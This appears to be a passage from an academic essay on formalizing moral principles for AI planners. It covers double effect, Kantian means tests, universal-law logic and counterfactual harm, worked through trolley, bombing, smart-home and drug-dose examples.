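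If the modeller has to choose the variables, his moral opinions may influence the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe in which people were more likely to call a result intentional if they disapproved of it. For example, we may be inclined to say that someone who diverts a trolley from a rare wildflower onto a workman intends to kill him, although the causal structure is the same as in the switch case. A modeller may merge the man's death and position into one variable because he already thinks the push is wrong, and the program's verdict would then only repeat his own.

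### The man overboard

The same problem affects HERA's case of the overloaded boat. Lindner and colleagues use a₁ for throwing the biggest person into the sea and describe the consequences with three equations:

- The boat sinks: c₁ := not a₁
- The biggest person dies: c₂ := a₁ or c₁
- The three others die: c₃ := c₁

The crew throws one man overboard, intending to save the other three. His death is worth −1 and the deaths of the others −3, while his survival is worth 1 and theirs 3. HERA's version of double effect permits the action.

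Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to break the rule against using harm as a means, but reply that the throw is not a but-for cause of the man's death, because he would have drowned with the others. This is true in their model, but it doesn't explain why the action passes the rule, which concerns whether his death causes the others to survive. If we force c₂ to be false, the crew has still thrown him out, the boat stays afloat and the other three live. The crew needs his weight out of the boat, just as the bystander on the bridge needs the other man's weight on the track.

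A small change to the case confirms this. Suppose the man could reach a raft if the boat sank, but not if the crew threw him out now. His equation becomes c₂ := a₁, so the throw does cause his death. The consequences of the throw are now worth −1 + 3 = 2, and his death still does not contribute to the rescue. HERA would therefore permit the crew to kill a man who would otherwise have lived.

In both the boat case and the footbridge case, someone saves others by throwing a heavy man to his death. Lindner and his co-authors get opposite verdicts because they use one variable for both the death and the fact that saves the others in the footbridge task, but two separate variables in the boat model. There may also be a moral difference that HERA does not test for, since the others in the boat would have been saved if the man had vanished, but the five on the track would not.

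### Quinn's direct agency

Warren Quinn tried to preserve what is right about double effect without requiring the agent to intend the harm itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he distinguishes between direct and indirect agency. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves someone because that involvement serves the agent's purpose, and the person is harmed at least partly as a result, even if the harm itself is of no use to the agent. In the trolley problem, the bystander on the footbridge uses a man's body to block the track, while the bystander at the switch has no use for the man on the other track.

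We could add this distinction to the tests for plans:

1. Label each fact with the person it is about.
2. Run the means test on every fact about a person, including facts with a utility of 0.
3. If a fact is a means, delete it and check whether some harm to the same person disappears.

In the new footbridge task, the man's being on the track is a means, and he survives if we delete that fact, so pushing him is direct agency. The switch task includes only whether the one man is alive or dead, and the five still survive if we delete his death, so pulling the switch is indirect agency. Turning the trolley in the loop case is direct agency whether we describe the hit and the death with one variable or two. Quinn's distinction therefore avoids the problem that made the ordinary means test fail.

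But it also covers many cases that seem innocent. When the robot sends the nurse with the medicine, her trip is a means and her sprained ankle results from it. Quinn would not have to forbid this, because he holds only that direct agency needs a greater benefit to justify it. A program would then need a figure for how much greater the benefit must be. In the footbridge task, we would have to count the man's death five times before the total stopped being positive, and the distinction gives us no reason to choose five.

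It also makes some uses of double effect harder to explain. Defenders often excuse a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades by treating his death as a side effect. In Quinn's terms he directly involves himself, so his act is of the more suspect kind. Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else had shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say the harm was intended. The obvious difference is that the soldier chose to do it, but the three steps above do not include a check for consent.

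### The smart home that would not evacuate

Using too few variables can make a program forbid something plainly right. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that used Juno with HERA's double-effect principle. A fire breaks out when it is dark. The system can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Its model includes these rules:

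- The lights are on if the system turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave the house if the system attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or there is no danger in the house.

Dennis and Fisher wanted the system to turn on the lights and evacuate the house. The lights being on has a utility of −1, because they consume resources, and people being safe has a utility of 10, so the plan's total is 9. Double effect still made it impermissible, because its fourth condition forbids a bad consequence from causing a good one, however large the benefit. Here the lights being on is a cause of people being safe, since if we force the lights to be off, nobody can see to leave and nobody is safe.

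The simplified model printed in the paper has other problems. It lists the lights being on as an intended consequence, so the system intends something with a negative utility. It also lists people leaving the house as intended, but not their safety, which is the only consequence with a stated positive utility.

The developers of Juno could not agree on how to fix the model. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource use as a further consequence of the lights being on. The −1 would then belong to a new fact, such as "electricity consumed". If we delete that fact, the lights stay on and people can still leave, so using electricity becomes a side effect. An example in the 2021 paper by Dennis and colleagues already treats resource use this way. Their smart home used utilitarian and Kantian tests instead of double effect, and they proved automatically that it evacuates whenever there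 is a fire.

Dennis's slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, contain an earlier version of the faulty model that also assigns −1 to people leaving the house. To fix that version, the modeller would have to move the negative value of the lights and also separate the act of leaving from whatever is bad about it.

This is the same change that made the push permissible. In both cases, we separate a useful fact from a bad one and assign negative utility only to the bad one. This change gives an answer that is correct for the lights but not for the man, and the means test doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

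We could instead apply the means condition only to serious harms, as the traditional doctrine does. But a light being on and a man's death both have a utility of −1 in these models, so a threshold would work only if the modellers used the same scale for everything. A separate label for harm to people would allow the evacuation, but it would also forbid a surgeon from amputating a leg to save the patient's life, unless the program made an exception for harms that benefit the person harmed.

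### Whether intentions matter at all

Thomson and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argue that an agent's intentions do not determine whether an act is permissible. Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory even though children nearby will die. She thought it absurd to answer that it depends on what he would intend by dropping the bombs. Scanlon accepts that we can learn something from a person's intentions about how he decides and what he is likely to do, but he thinks we confuse judging how the person decides with judging the act.

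The two cars are a good example for their side. If double effect forbids the second car to hit the dog, its only alternative is to hit the human. Surely it should hit the dog, even though it likes killing dogs. That liking is a good reason to take the car off the road, because it will go after dogs even when no human is in danger.

Markoč agrees that intentions in themselves are irrelevant to permissibility, but he thinks the best-known arguments for this view fail. One argument is that people who disagree confuse different moral categories. Another is that we cannot choose our intentions, but he replies that we can choose to act for a particular reason. He thinks the best evidence for the view is that nobody has shown that intentions do matter. Intentions can still matter indirectly, since a vicious character may be a sign of future harm.

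A defender of the planning tests could reply to Thomson that the means test can be applied without examining anyone's state of mind. The pilot can study the target to find out whether his plan would still work if the children survived. But the planning version of double effect also depends on the agent's goal. It permits the bystander at the switch to pull the lever if her goal is to save the five, but forbids it if her goal is "man = dead". Thomson and Scanlon would reply that her goal affects how we should judge her, not whether she may pull the lever.

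We could also test a plan without referring to the agent's goal. For each harm that the plan causes, we would delete the harm, replay the plan and check whether the remaining good still outweighs all the harm in the original run. In the switch case, the five would survive even if the man did not die, so pulling the switch is permissible whatever the bystander wants. In the original footbridge task, the five would die if the man did not, so pushing him is impermissible. Both cars are permitted to hit the dog, because the human would still be safe if the dog survived. This test does not require access to anyone's intentions, so we could apply it to a language model's plan if we had a causal model of the plan's effects. But it would still permit the push if the modeller described the man's death and his position as separate facts, because deleting his death would leave his body blocking the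 trolley.

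## Testing whether a person is used merely as a means

Pushing the man off the footbridge can pass the test for harmful means if the modeller separates his death from his position on the track. The Kantian means principle doesn't depend on harm. It forbids the push in either model because the bystander uses the man to save others and does nothing for his sake.

Using someone merely as a means can wrong her without harming her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes a salesman who threatens to reveal something private about his office manager unless she gives him the latest sales leads. Nearly everyone in the office already knows it, so she thinks he is making a bad joke. She gives him the leads because company policy entitles him to them. She loses nothing, but some philosophers think he treated her merely as a means and acted wrongly. Others think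 he only revealed a bad attitude towards her.

### Kantian causal agency models

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turn the Humanity Formula into a test for the HERA library. They do not claim to have found the correct interpretation of Kant, only one precise enough for a program to apply. The test needs to know who is affected by what, so they add persons to the causal agency model for single decisions. A Kantian causal agency model has eight parts, (A, B, C, F, G, P, K, W). For the switch case these are:

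- A, the actions: "pull".
- B, background conditions outside the agent's control: none here.
- C, the consequences: survive1 to survive6, one for each person on the tracks.
- F, the structural equations: survive1 to survive5 := pull, and survive6 := not pull.
- G, the goals of each action: pulling has the goals survive1 to survive5.
- P, the persons who count morally: person1 to person6. The agent counts too, if the action affects her.
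- K, a relation that records which actions and consequences affect whom, for better (+) or worse (−). For example, survive1 affects person1 positively, and its absence affects him negatively.
- W, the options: each makes exactly one action true and fixes the background conditions.

There are no utilities. K records whether something is good or bad for a person, but not how good or bad.

An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none of its goals affects that person negatively. Lindner and Bentzen give two definitions of treating someone as a means, both of which use but-for causes:

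- Reading 1: the action causes something that affects the person, and this in turn causes one of the action's goals. The "something" can be the action itself.
- Reading 2: the action causes something that affects the person, whether or not it helps to achieve a goal.

Under either reading, it makes no difference whether the effect on the person is good or bad. The action is permissible if it treats everyone whom it treats as a means also as an end:

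for every p in P: Means(p) → End(p)

In the switch case, pulling the lever causes the death of person6, which affects him. If we force him to survive while the bystander still pulls the lever, the other five survive as before, so his death does not cause any of her goals. He is therefore not a means under Reading 1, and she may pull the lever. Under Reading 2, the fact that the pull causes his death is enough to make him a means. Since none of her goals benefits him, she may not pull it. Bentzen and Lindner (2017), in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, state both verdicts and add that both readings permit doing nothing.

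Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is closer to what we ordinarily mean by using someone, and Reading 2 to what some people expect of Kantian ethics. They leave the choice to the modeller. Reading 2 resembles a rule by Berreby and colleagues. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes this rule as forbidding an action if it causes an event that involves a person and is not the aim of the action. Reading 2 is less strict, because it allows an effect that is not itself a goal as long as some other goal benefits the person. According to the survey, a problem with the means principle is that, taken literally, it rules out affecting anyone without their consent.

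### The paper's cases

Lindner and Bentzen try their definitions on several cases, some of them Kant's own. Both readings give the same verdict in each case below.

| Case | Goal | Who is a means | Also an end? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob kills himself to escape pain | Bob is dead | Bob: the act affects him and causes the goal | No: no goal benefits him | Forbidden |
| Bob has a leg amputated to survive | Bob survives | Bob: the amputation affects him and causes the goal | Yes: he benefits from surviving | Permitted |
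| Bob gives Alice flowers because her delight will please Celia | Celia is happy | Alice: her happiness affects her and causes Celia's | No: no goal benefits her | Forbidden |
| The same, but Bob also wants Alice to be happy | Celia and Alice are happy | Alice, for the same reason | Yes: her happiness is a goal | Permitted |
| Bob borrows $100 from Alice, intending to keep it | Bob keeps the money | Alice: the loan affects her and causes the goal | No: the goal is bad for her | Forbidden |

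The verdict on suicide depends on which goals the modeller includes. Bob wants relief from pain, but the only goal in the model is his death. If we added "Bob's pain ends" as a goal that benefits him, he would count as an end and the test would permit the suicide. Lindner and Bentzen would probably reply that relief can't benefit someone who no longer exists. The modeller has to accept or reject that philosophical claim before running the test.

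The flower example shows that the Kantian principle can be stricter than double effect. Giving flowers is not bad in itself, and all its consequences are good, so double effect permits it. Lindner and Bentzen call it immoral because Bob doesn't care whether Alice is happy for her own sake. They admit that the principle is demanding. A passenger must count the taxi driver's earnings among her goals, and someone who fights off a murderer must aim to keep him out of jail.

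Double effect, strictly applied, forbids the amputation, but the Kantian principle permits it without a special exception, because the goal benefits the same person who is harmed.

In Kant's next example, about refusing to help, Alice is drowning and Bob can rescue her or refrain. The equation is drown := accident and not rescue. Refraining has no goals and does not appear in the equation, so it causes nothing and Bob isn't using Alice. Both readings therefore permit refraining. Kant thought we also have wider duties to further other people's ends, so Lindner and Bentzen add a "meritorious principle": among the permissible actions, choose one whose goals benefit the most people. Rescuing Alice benefits one person and refraining benefits nobody, so Bob should rescue her.

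Under this principle, only the number of people who benefit matters, not how much each one benefits. If Bob could instead bring coffee to two friends for their enjoyment, the principle would require him to do so.

Lindner and Bentzen could not handle Kant's example of neglected talent. Bob could become a great artist but would rather be lazy and enjoy life. He isn't using anyone, and the goals of both options benefit only him, so the meritorious principle does not favour either. Lindner and Bentzen reject the solution of adding people who would enjoy his art, because Kant considered developing one's talents a duty to oneself. Kant's reason was that laziness does not advance humanity, but Lindner and Bentzen could not say what advancing humanity means beyond people feeling happy.

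### How the result depends on who is affected

The test does well on the version of the footbridge case in which an automatic brake stops the trolley and the man climbs back unhurt. Suppose the modeller records that being on the track affects him. If we force him to stay off the track, the five die, so he is a means. No goal benefits him, so the test forbids the push even though nobody is harmed. For the same reason, it does not matter whether his death and his position are one fact or two.

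But the result depends heavily on what the modeller enters in K. In the suicide, amputation and loan models, the action itself affects the person. In the switch model, only the sixth person's survival or death affects him. A modeller might reasonably think that steering a tram at a man already affects him, and enter "pull" as affecting person6 negatively. Since pulling causes every goal, he is then a means even under Reading 1, and the test forbids pulling the lever. Olson (2026) criticises the test on these grounds in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, calling its notion of "affect" informal and subjective.

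The weakness of but-for causes in cases of overdetermination also affects this test, because an agent can pass it by using more people than she needs. Suppose the bystander pushes two heavy men off the bridge with one shove, and either man would be enough to stop the trolley. According to K, being on the track affects each of them. If we force one man to stay off the track, the other still stops the trolley, so neither man is a means under Reading 1. The test therefore permits her to push both men, although it would forbid her to push only one.

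### Consent

Kant said a false promise is wrong because the lender "cannot possibly" agree to what the borrower is doing. The model does not represent whether the lender can agree. Its equations and effects would be the same if Bob stole the $100, or if Alice knowingly gave him the money to keep, since she would still be $100 poorer. The test would therefore forbid him to accept a gift.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of consent matters. Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, discusses four answers and finds problems with each:

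- The person actually consents. A genocidal dictator performs deadly experiments on prisoners, and one of them happens to agree because he thinks the results will save many lives. She doesn't care what he thinks, so his agreement hardly changes how she is treating him.
- The person could rationally consent. Derek Parfit argued that the man on the footbridge could, since more people would survive. This would permit pushing him against his will.
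- The nature of the action leaves room for consent. Deception doesn't, but a surgeon who takes a healthy man's organs does, because a radical altruist could agree. The surgeon would then not be using an unwilling victim merely as a means.
- The person could consent to the principle on which the agent acts. A drowning man can't agree to a principle of never helping anyone, but a passer-by who ignores him isn't using him.

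Kleingeld's own account is about how the agent reasons. An agent uses someone merely as a means if she uses him for her ends without making that use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on his genuine consent to being used in that way. The dictator sets no such condition with any prisoner, and so uses all of them merely as means, including the one who agrees.

Kleingeld also holds that a person can contribute causally to someone else's ends without being used. If I buy you food while you are asleep, I do something you wanted, but you haven't used me. Lindner and Bentzen's test gives the same result because it counts only effects that the agent's own action causes. They also intend their models to represent what the agent believes, so an agent uses only people she knowingly affects. This fits Kleingeld's example of a woman at a dark music festival who sits on an unconscious man, thinking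 he is a bag.

However, an action can affect someone and help achieve a goal without using that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child who is about to fall from a balcony. Pushing the spectator affects her and causes the child's rescue, so she is a means under Reading 1. Because no goal benefits her, the test forbids the push. On one account in the encyclopedia, the usher isn't using the spectator, because she doesn't intend the spectator's presence to contribute to the rescue. We could check this by removing the spectator from the model, the method Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use in their test for means. Without the spectator, the usher would still save the child, and more easily.

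The test can also be too permissive. Kleingeld argues that a slave owner who lets his slaves rest in the midday heat still uses them merely as means, since the decision is entirely his. But the test counts the slaves as ends if their rest, which benefits them, is one of his goals and none of his other goals is bad for them. In other cases the test can be too strict. If a medical researcher's only goal is to cure future patients, the test forbids her to use volunteers who understand the study and have agreed to take part, although Kleingeld's account permits it.

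According to the encyclopedia, under a definition based on actual consent it seems wrong even for a woman to move into a man's shadow, without asking him, to keep the light out of her eyes. Lindner and Bentzen's test permits this as long as the modeller records that it doesn't affect him. The encyclopedia also describes Melissa Fahmy's account, on which using someone is wrong if it violates a duty to that person. A program would need a list of duties to apply this account.

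Even a perfect test of whether someone is used merely as a means would not settle whether an action is permissible. Kleingeld imagines a man who resuscitates an unconscious jogger only to become famous. He uses the jogger merely as a means, and Kleingeld thinks his principle is wrong, but he is still permitted to save the jogger's life. Lindner and Bentzen's test would forbid the resuscitation, because it brings about his fame, and fame, his only goal, does nothing for the jogger.

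### A logic for the universal law

Olson starts from another of Kant's formulas, the Formula of Universal Law. It tells us to act only on a principle, or maxim, that we could at the same time will everyone to follow. Olson writes a maxim as For(action, purpose). His logic, FULL, uses Christine Korsgaard's and Onora O'Neill's interpretation, under which a maxim is wrong if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone with that purpose did the same.

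The logic has separate operators for doing, willing and causing something. If an agent acts on a maxim, it follows that she does the action, wills the purpose and takes the action to cause it. Causation is weaker here than in HERA. The only rule for it is that if an agent does an action that causes a result, the result occurs. The result might also have occurred without the action. Omissions can be causes too, whereas refraining causes nothing in Lindner and Bentzen's model of the drowning.

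A maxim M is permissible if the agent can will both M and its universal version, UL(M), without contradiction:

Perm(M) if and only if Wills(a, UL(M)) and Wills(a, M) do not lead to a contradiction

Olson proves verdicts for three maxims. In the first, Karli falsely promises to repay Jan so that she can get money to travel:

1. The universal version says that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone. Someone else wants travel money, so there are false promises.
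2. People believe promises only if nobody makes false ones, so nobody believes them.
3. A promise gets money only if the other person believes it, so Karli's promise won't get her any.
4. But in acting on her maxim, she wills that it will. This is a contradiction, so the maxim is impermissible.

The second step assumes that one false promise is enough to make everyone stop believing promises, which is too strong. If that were true, Karli's own promise would already defeat itself, and the contradiction would follow from her maxim alone, without universalizing it. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

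In the second case, Karli murders Jan, a rival candidate, to get a job and keep it securely. If everyone did this, someone who wanted the job would murder Karli, so murder would not make her position secure. The universal version is needed to produce this contradiction, but the result also depends on her purpose. If she only wanted Jan dead, the facts Olson supplies would not produce a contradiction, and the logic would permit the murder unless we added more facts, for example that someone wants Karli dead too.

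In the third case, Karli never helps anyone so that she has more time for leisure. If everyone did this, nobody would help her, and Olson assumes that nobody can live without some help. She has to be alive to will anything, so she cannot will the universal version without contradiction. Olson concludes that she must help someone at some point, whereas Lindner and Bentzen needed a separate principle to reach a duty to help. As printed, however, Olson's conclusion is that she must help someone *for the purpose of leisure*, because his definition of obligation reverses the action but keeps the purpose.

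Including the purpose lets the logic distinguish between two people who cut someone with a knife, one to get a job and the other to save a willing patient. But Olson assumes that someone has already described the maxim properly. If we described the murder as "destroying a collection of cells", the logic might permit it. He accepts that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgment.

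### From single actions to plans

Neither paper extends its test to plans. Each option in Lindner and Bentzen's models contains exactly one action, and Olson's maxims pair one behaviour with one purpose.

We could extend Reading 1 by adding persons and the relation K to a planning task. For each fact that affects a person, the program would delete the fact, replay the plan and check whether the goal fails. If the goal fails, the program would check whether it contains a fact that is good for that person and none that is bad for them. To detect the case of the bystander who pushes two men, the program would also have to delete several facts at once.

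Goals would matter more in practice with a planner than they do in a model of one decision. When Bob adds Alice's happiness to his goals, the verdict changes, but he still gives her the same flowers. If a robot has to take a taxi and its only goal is to be at the station, its plan need not include paying the driver. If we add "driver = paid" to the goal, the plan has to include paying him.

A planning task can also represent part of Kleingeld's consent condition. We could make "driver = agreed" a precondition of the ride, so that the robot skips the ride if we delete the driver's agreement and replay the plan. But Kleingeld imagines a dictator who experiments only on people who consent, because she finds this funny. Her plan would have a consent precondition too, and Kleingeld thinks she still uses her subjects merely as means, since she would drop the condition whenever she felt like it.

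## What the causal tests detect that a reward does not

Many programs maximise a reward without examining how a plan produces its results. A reward is a number that a designer attaches to states, actions or whole histories, and the program adds these numbers up. If some reward led to the same verdicts as the causal tests, designers could use it instead of building a causal model.

### One penalty for both trolley cases

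A score that counts only deaths is the same for the switch and the footbridge. If each death lowers the score by w, acting lowers it by w and doing nothing lowers it by 5w in both cases, whatever the size of w.

The designer could make killing worse than letting die by subtracting an extra k from the utility for each death the agent causes. With the utilities of Lindner and colleagues, pulling the lever and pushing the man are then each worth 4 − k, and doing nothing is worth −4 in either case. The agent acts in both cases if k is less than 8 and in neither if k is greater than 8, so no value of k permits pulling the lever but forbids pushing the man.

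A separate penalty on pushing would distinguish the two cases, so the cases show only that a reward for outcomes alone is not enough. They do not show whether a reward that also covers actions, or the whole course of events, could replace the causal tests.

### Two bombings with the same history

A pair of invented tasks, based on the two bomber pilots, shows that a reward could not detect what the causal tests detect. A pilot can drop a bomb that destroys a munitions factory and kills the civilians who live beside it. Here p means that the factory is destroyed, h that the civilians are dead, and g that the war is over.

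- Initial state: p, h and g are false.
- Goal: g.
- Action "bomb": no precondition. It makes p and h true.
- Event "surrender", at time 1: in task A, g becomes true if p is true. In task B, g becomes true if h is true.
- Moral utility: 5 for g, −1 for h, and 0 for everything else, including the action.

In task A the enemy surrenders because it has run out of munitions. In task B it surrenders because the deaths terrify it.

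| Run | p | h | g in task A | g in task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb at once | true | true | true | true |
| Wait one step, then bomb | true | true | false | false |
| Do nothing | false | false | false | false |
| Bomb at once, with h deleted | true | false | true | false |

Only the bomb changes p and h, and it changes them together, so they are either both true or both false in any run the pilot can carry out. The enemy therefore surrenders in both tasks or in neither. Every sequence of actions leads through the same states in task A as in task B, so any reward on states, actions or histories gives the sequence the same total in both. An agent that maximises such a reward has no reason to act differently in the two tasks.

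The last row of the table shows the replay that the means test requires. When we delete the deaths from the effects of the bomb, the war still ends in task A but not in task B, so the deaths are a side effect in A and a means in B. The other conditions of double effect hold in both tasks: bombing is neutral, ending the war is a good goal, no goal is bad, and the total is 5 − 1 = 4. Double effect therefore permits the bombing in task A and forbids it in task B.

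The do-no-harm test forbids the plan in both A and B because the civilians live without the bomb. The test removes actions but does not change their effects directly, so each replay is something the pilot could really have done.

A reward can do better if the pilot has more options, such as a precision bomb that destroys the factory and spares the civilians. In task A this bomb ends the war for a total of 5, so an agent that maximises the total will choose it over the ordinary bomb. In task B the precision bomb achieves nothing, so the same agent will drop the ordinary bomb for a total of 4. A penalty on harm makes an agent avoid deaths it doesn't need, but it stops the agent from using deaths it does need only if the penalty is larger than the benefit, and a penalty that large would also forbid the original plan in task A.

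### States that nobody reaches

Tasks A and B differ only in what happens when one of p and h is true and the other is false, as when the factory is destroyed and the civilians are alive. The pilot can't bring about such a state with the ordinary bomb, so he can't learn which task he is in, however many times he flies the mission.

This is a problem for any program that learns its causal model from the agent's own experience. Both models fit the records equally well, so the verdict of the means test would depend on which one the program adopted. The program needs evidence from elsewhere, such as reports on the enemy's stock of shells, or a raid by another pilot who warned the civilians first. Someone who maximises a reward doesn't need this evidence, because confusing A with B makes no difference to the total reward. The means test can detect a difference that doesn't affect the reward, but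 only if the model is right about a state that nobody in the story sees.

The pilot's own model matters as well. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm of a decision relative to an AI's internal model, which may differ from the true one. Harm depends on the result the AI's model predicts for that decision in circumstances where a baseline decision had a harmless result. A pilot who believes he is in task A and one who believes he is in task B will fly the same missions for the same reward, so their behaviour won't reveal which of them is relying on the deaths.

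### Penalising bad means

A designer who uses the reward to penalise bad means still needs the means test. In task B, she could change the value of h from −1 to −10, so that bombing is worth −5 and doing nothing is better. But the same reward would forbid the bombing in task A, which double effect permits. She therefore needs a different reward for each task, and to choose between them she has to apply the means test by checking whether the war would end if the civilians survived.

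She could also add a variable to the state that records what makes the enemy surrender, and penalise the deaths only if its value is "terror". A single reward would then cover both tasks. But she would still have to find out what makes the enemy surrender and decide that this matters, which again amounts to running the test by hand.

A reward can still express these verdicts. For any single task, a designer could give every forbidden plan a very low number. A program could also run the means test on each plan and subtract a penalty if the plan fails. This would suit the milder, secular version of double effect, in which harm as a means needs a stronger justification than harm as a side effect. But the reward would only encode the result of the causal test.

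The same applies to more elaborate scores. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (Upreti, Ciupa and Belle, 2025) describes an agent that multiplies the probability of a circumstance, the probability that a certain ethical priority applies in it, and the utility of an action given both. It adds up the products and chooses the action with the highest sum. In the paper's example, a self-driving car has to minimise casualties first, then damage, then interference with its course. The formula has no step that checks whether a casualty helps the car reach its goal, so the modeller would have to build the answer into the utilities.

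### Harm when outcomes are uncertain

A doctor usually doesn't know how a patient will respond to a drug. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Since 80% of patients recover with either treatment, an agent that looks only at recoveries and deaths will be indifferent between them. According to the paper, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, because it kills nobody who would have lived without it.

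They define the harm of an action by comparing it with a default action, which here is giving no treatment:

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* under the default, given a and y) × max(0, U(default, y*) − U(a, y))

Here a is the action, y is what happened and y* is what might have happened under the default. U is the utility for the person affected, and the sum runs over all possible values of y*. The calculation first uses the actual result to update what is known about the patient. It then works out the possible results under the default action and counts only those in which he would have been better off. Benefit is defined the same way, with the two utilities swapped.

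| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80% | 80% |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0% | 10% |

For each treatment, the benefit minus the harm is 30 percentage points, the amount by which the treatment raises the recovery rate above 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, the gain in expected utility over the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit.

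To change this, they subtract a penalty for harm, so the agent maximises U − λh, where h is the harm and λ is the agent's aversion to it. If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, with λ = 1, treatment 1 is worth 0.8 and treatment 2 is worth 0.7.

This penalty differs from ordinary risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply her investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the certain $10, whatever the size of the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. It treats the market's swings as if it had caused them. An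 assistant that penalises harm compares each result with what Alice would have had if it had left her investment alone. The extra $10 never makes her worse off, so it counts as a benefit with no harm.

Counterfactual harm, a version of the do-no-harm test for uncertain outcomes, does not distinguish the switch from the footbridge, because it measures how much harm an action causes, whether or not the harm is a means to anything. If the default is to do nothing, acting lowers the one man's utility from 1 to −1 in both cases, which is a harm of 2, and does not harm the five. Acting is then worth 4 − 2λ, and doing nothing is worth −4. The agent therefore acts in both cases if λ is below 4 and in neither if it is above 4.

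### Why the penalty can't be fixed in advance

Perhaps a designer could avoid the counterfactual calculation by penalizing deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1. Richens and colleagues call such an objective factual. It assigns a number to each combination of circumstances, action and outcome, and anyone can compute its average from data without a causal model.

"Counterfactual Harm" proves that an agent can't in general be kept from harmful choices by a factual objective, which scores only what actually happens. The paper calls an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and causes less expected harm. Its theorem covers a default action and two others, where the best outcome of each action is better than the worst outcome of either of the others. Under that condition, for every factual objective, there is some change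 in how actions produce outcomes after which maximising the objective can lead to strictly harmful choices. Retraining the agent after the change doesn't help if the objective stays the same.

Swapping the two treatments shows how this can happen. Suppose treatment 1 now kills 20% of patients, while treatment 2 cures 60% and leaves the others as they were. Both recovery rates are still 80%. The designer's objective still penalizes deaths after treatment 2 more heavily, so the agent chooses treatment 1, which is now the harmful one.

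An agent that maximises U − λh with a positive λ never makes a strictly harmful choice, because another action with at least as much utility and less harm would score higher. But this guarantee assumes that the agent calculates harm with the correct causal model. The swap leaves the recovery rates unchanged, so an agent that saw only who recovered would not notice it and would keep giving treatment 1. Richens and colleagues assume that the model is known, and point out that we can still calculate an upper limit on the harm when it isn't. In this example, we can infer from recovery rates of 50% and 80% only that a treatment harms between 0% and 20% of patients. The theorem also proves only that a dangerous change exists, not how likely one is.

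### Choosing a dose

Richens and colleagues applied their method to the antipsychotic aripiprazole. They used a statistical model, fitted to randomised trial data, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms will improve at each daily dose. The default was a dose of zero, so a patient counted as harmed if his symptoms would have been milder without the drug.

The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, a small extra improvement came with a lot of extra harm. Lowering the dose could halve the expected harm while losing only 0.2% of the improvement, or cut the harm by 90% while losing 2%.

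They also tried an objective that penalises variance. In the original model, it selected less harmful doses because results varied more at higher doses. They then changed the model so that untreated patients' results varied a lot and treatment made results more predictable. The objective then chose doses that were less effective and more harmful than the dose with the greatest expected improvement.

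These figures come from a model, and nobody gave patients the new doses. The harm figures also depend on how each patient would have done without the drug. To work this out, the calculation changes his dose and assumes that the random terms describing him stay the same. The trials can't confirm this assumption because we never see one patient's results on two doses at the same time. A different assumption could fit the trials equally well and imply a different amount of harm.

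### Harm compared with what?

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) agree that treatment 1 is less harmful than treatment 2, but they calculate that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. They object that Richens and colleagues use but-for causes, compare each treatment only with no treatment instead of considering all the options together, and treat the result of no treatment as the standard.

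*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) replaces the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being against which we judge the result. An action harms a person if he ends up below this level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this result instead of a better one. The paper uses Halpern's definition of causation, which lets us hold some of the actual facts fixed while we change the action. The amount of harm is the gap between the person's actual utility and the lower of the default utility and the utility of the better result.

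The default utility for the two treatments is that of being cured. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and all of these deaths count, including those of patients whom the disease would have killed anyway. With treatment 1, 20% of patients die of the disease. Treatment 2 would have cured 80% of them, so choosing treatment 1 instead caused the deaths of 16% of all patients.

Beckers and colleagues think that making no treatment the default has an absurd consequence. A doctor who treats nobody then harms nobody, so no treatment would be preferable to treatment 2. An agent that only minimises harm would have this preference, but an agent that maximises U − λh gets 0.5 from no treatment and 0.8 − 0.1λ from treatment 2, so it refuses treatment 2 only if λ is above 3. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute about precision medicine. One side would treat a patient whenever treatment raises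 his average chance of recovery. Mueller and Pearl, on the other side, seem to want treatment only if the probability of benefit is more than (1 + λ) times the probability of harm. Treatment 2 meets this condition if 0.4 > (1 + λ) × 0.1, which again requires λ to be below 3.

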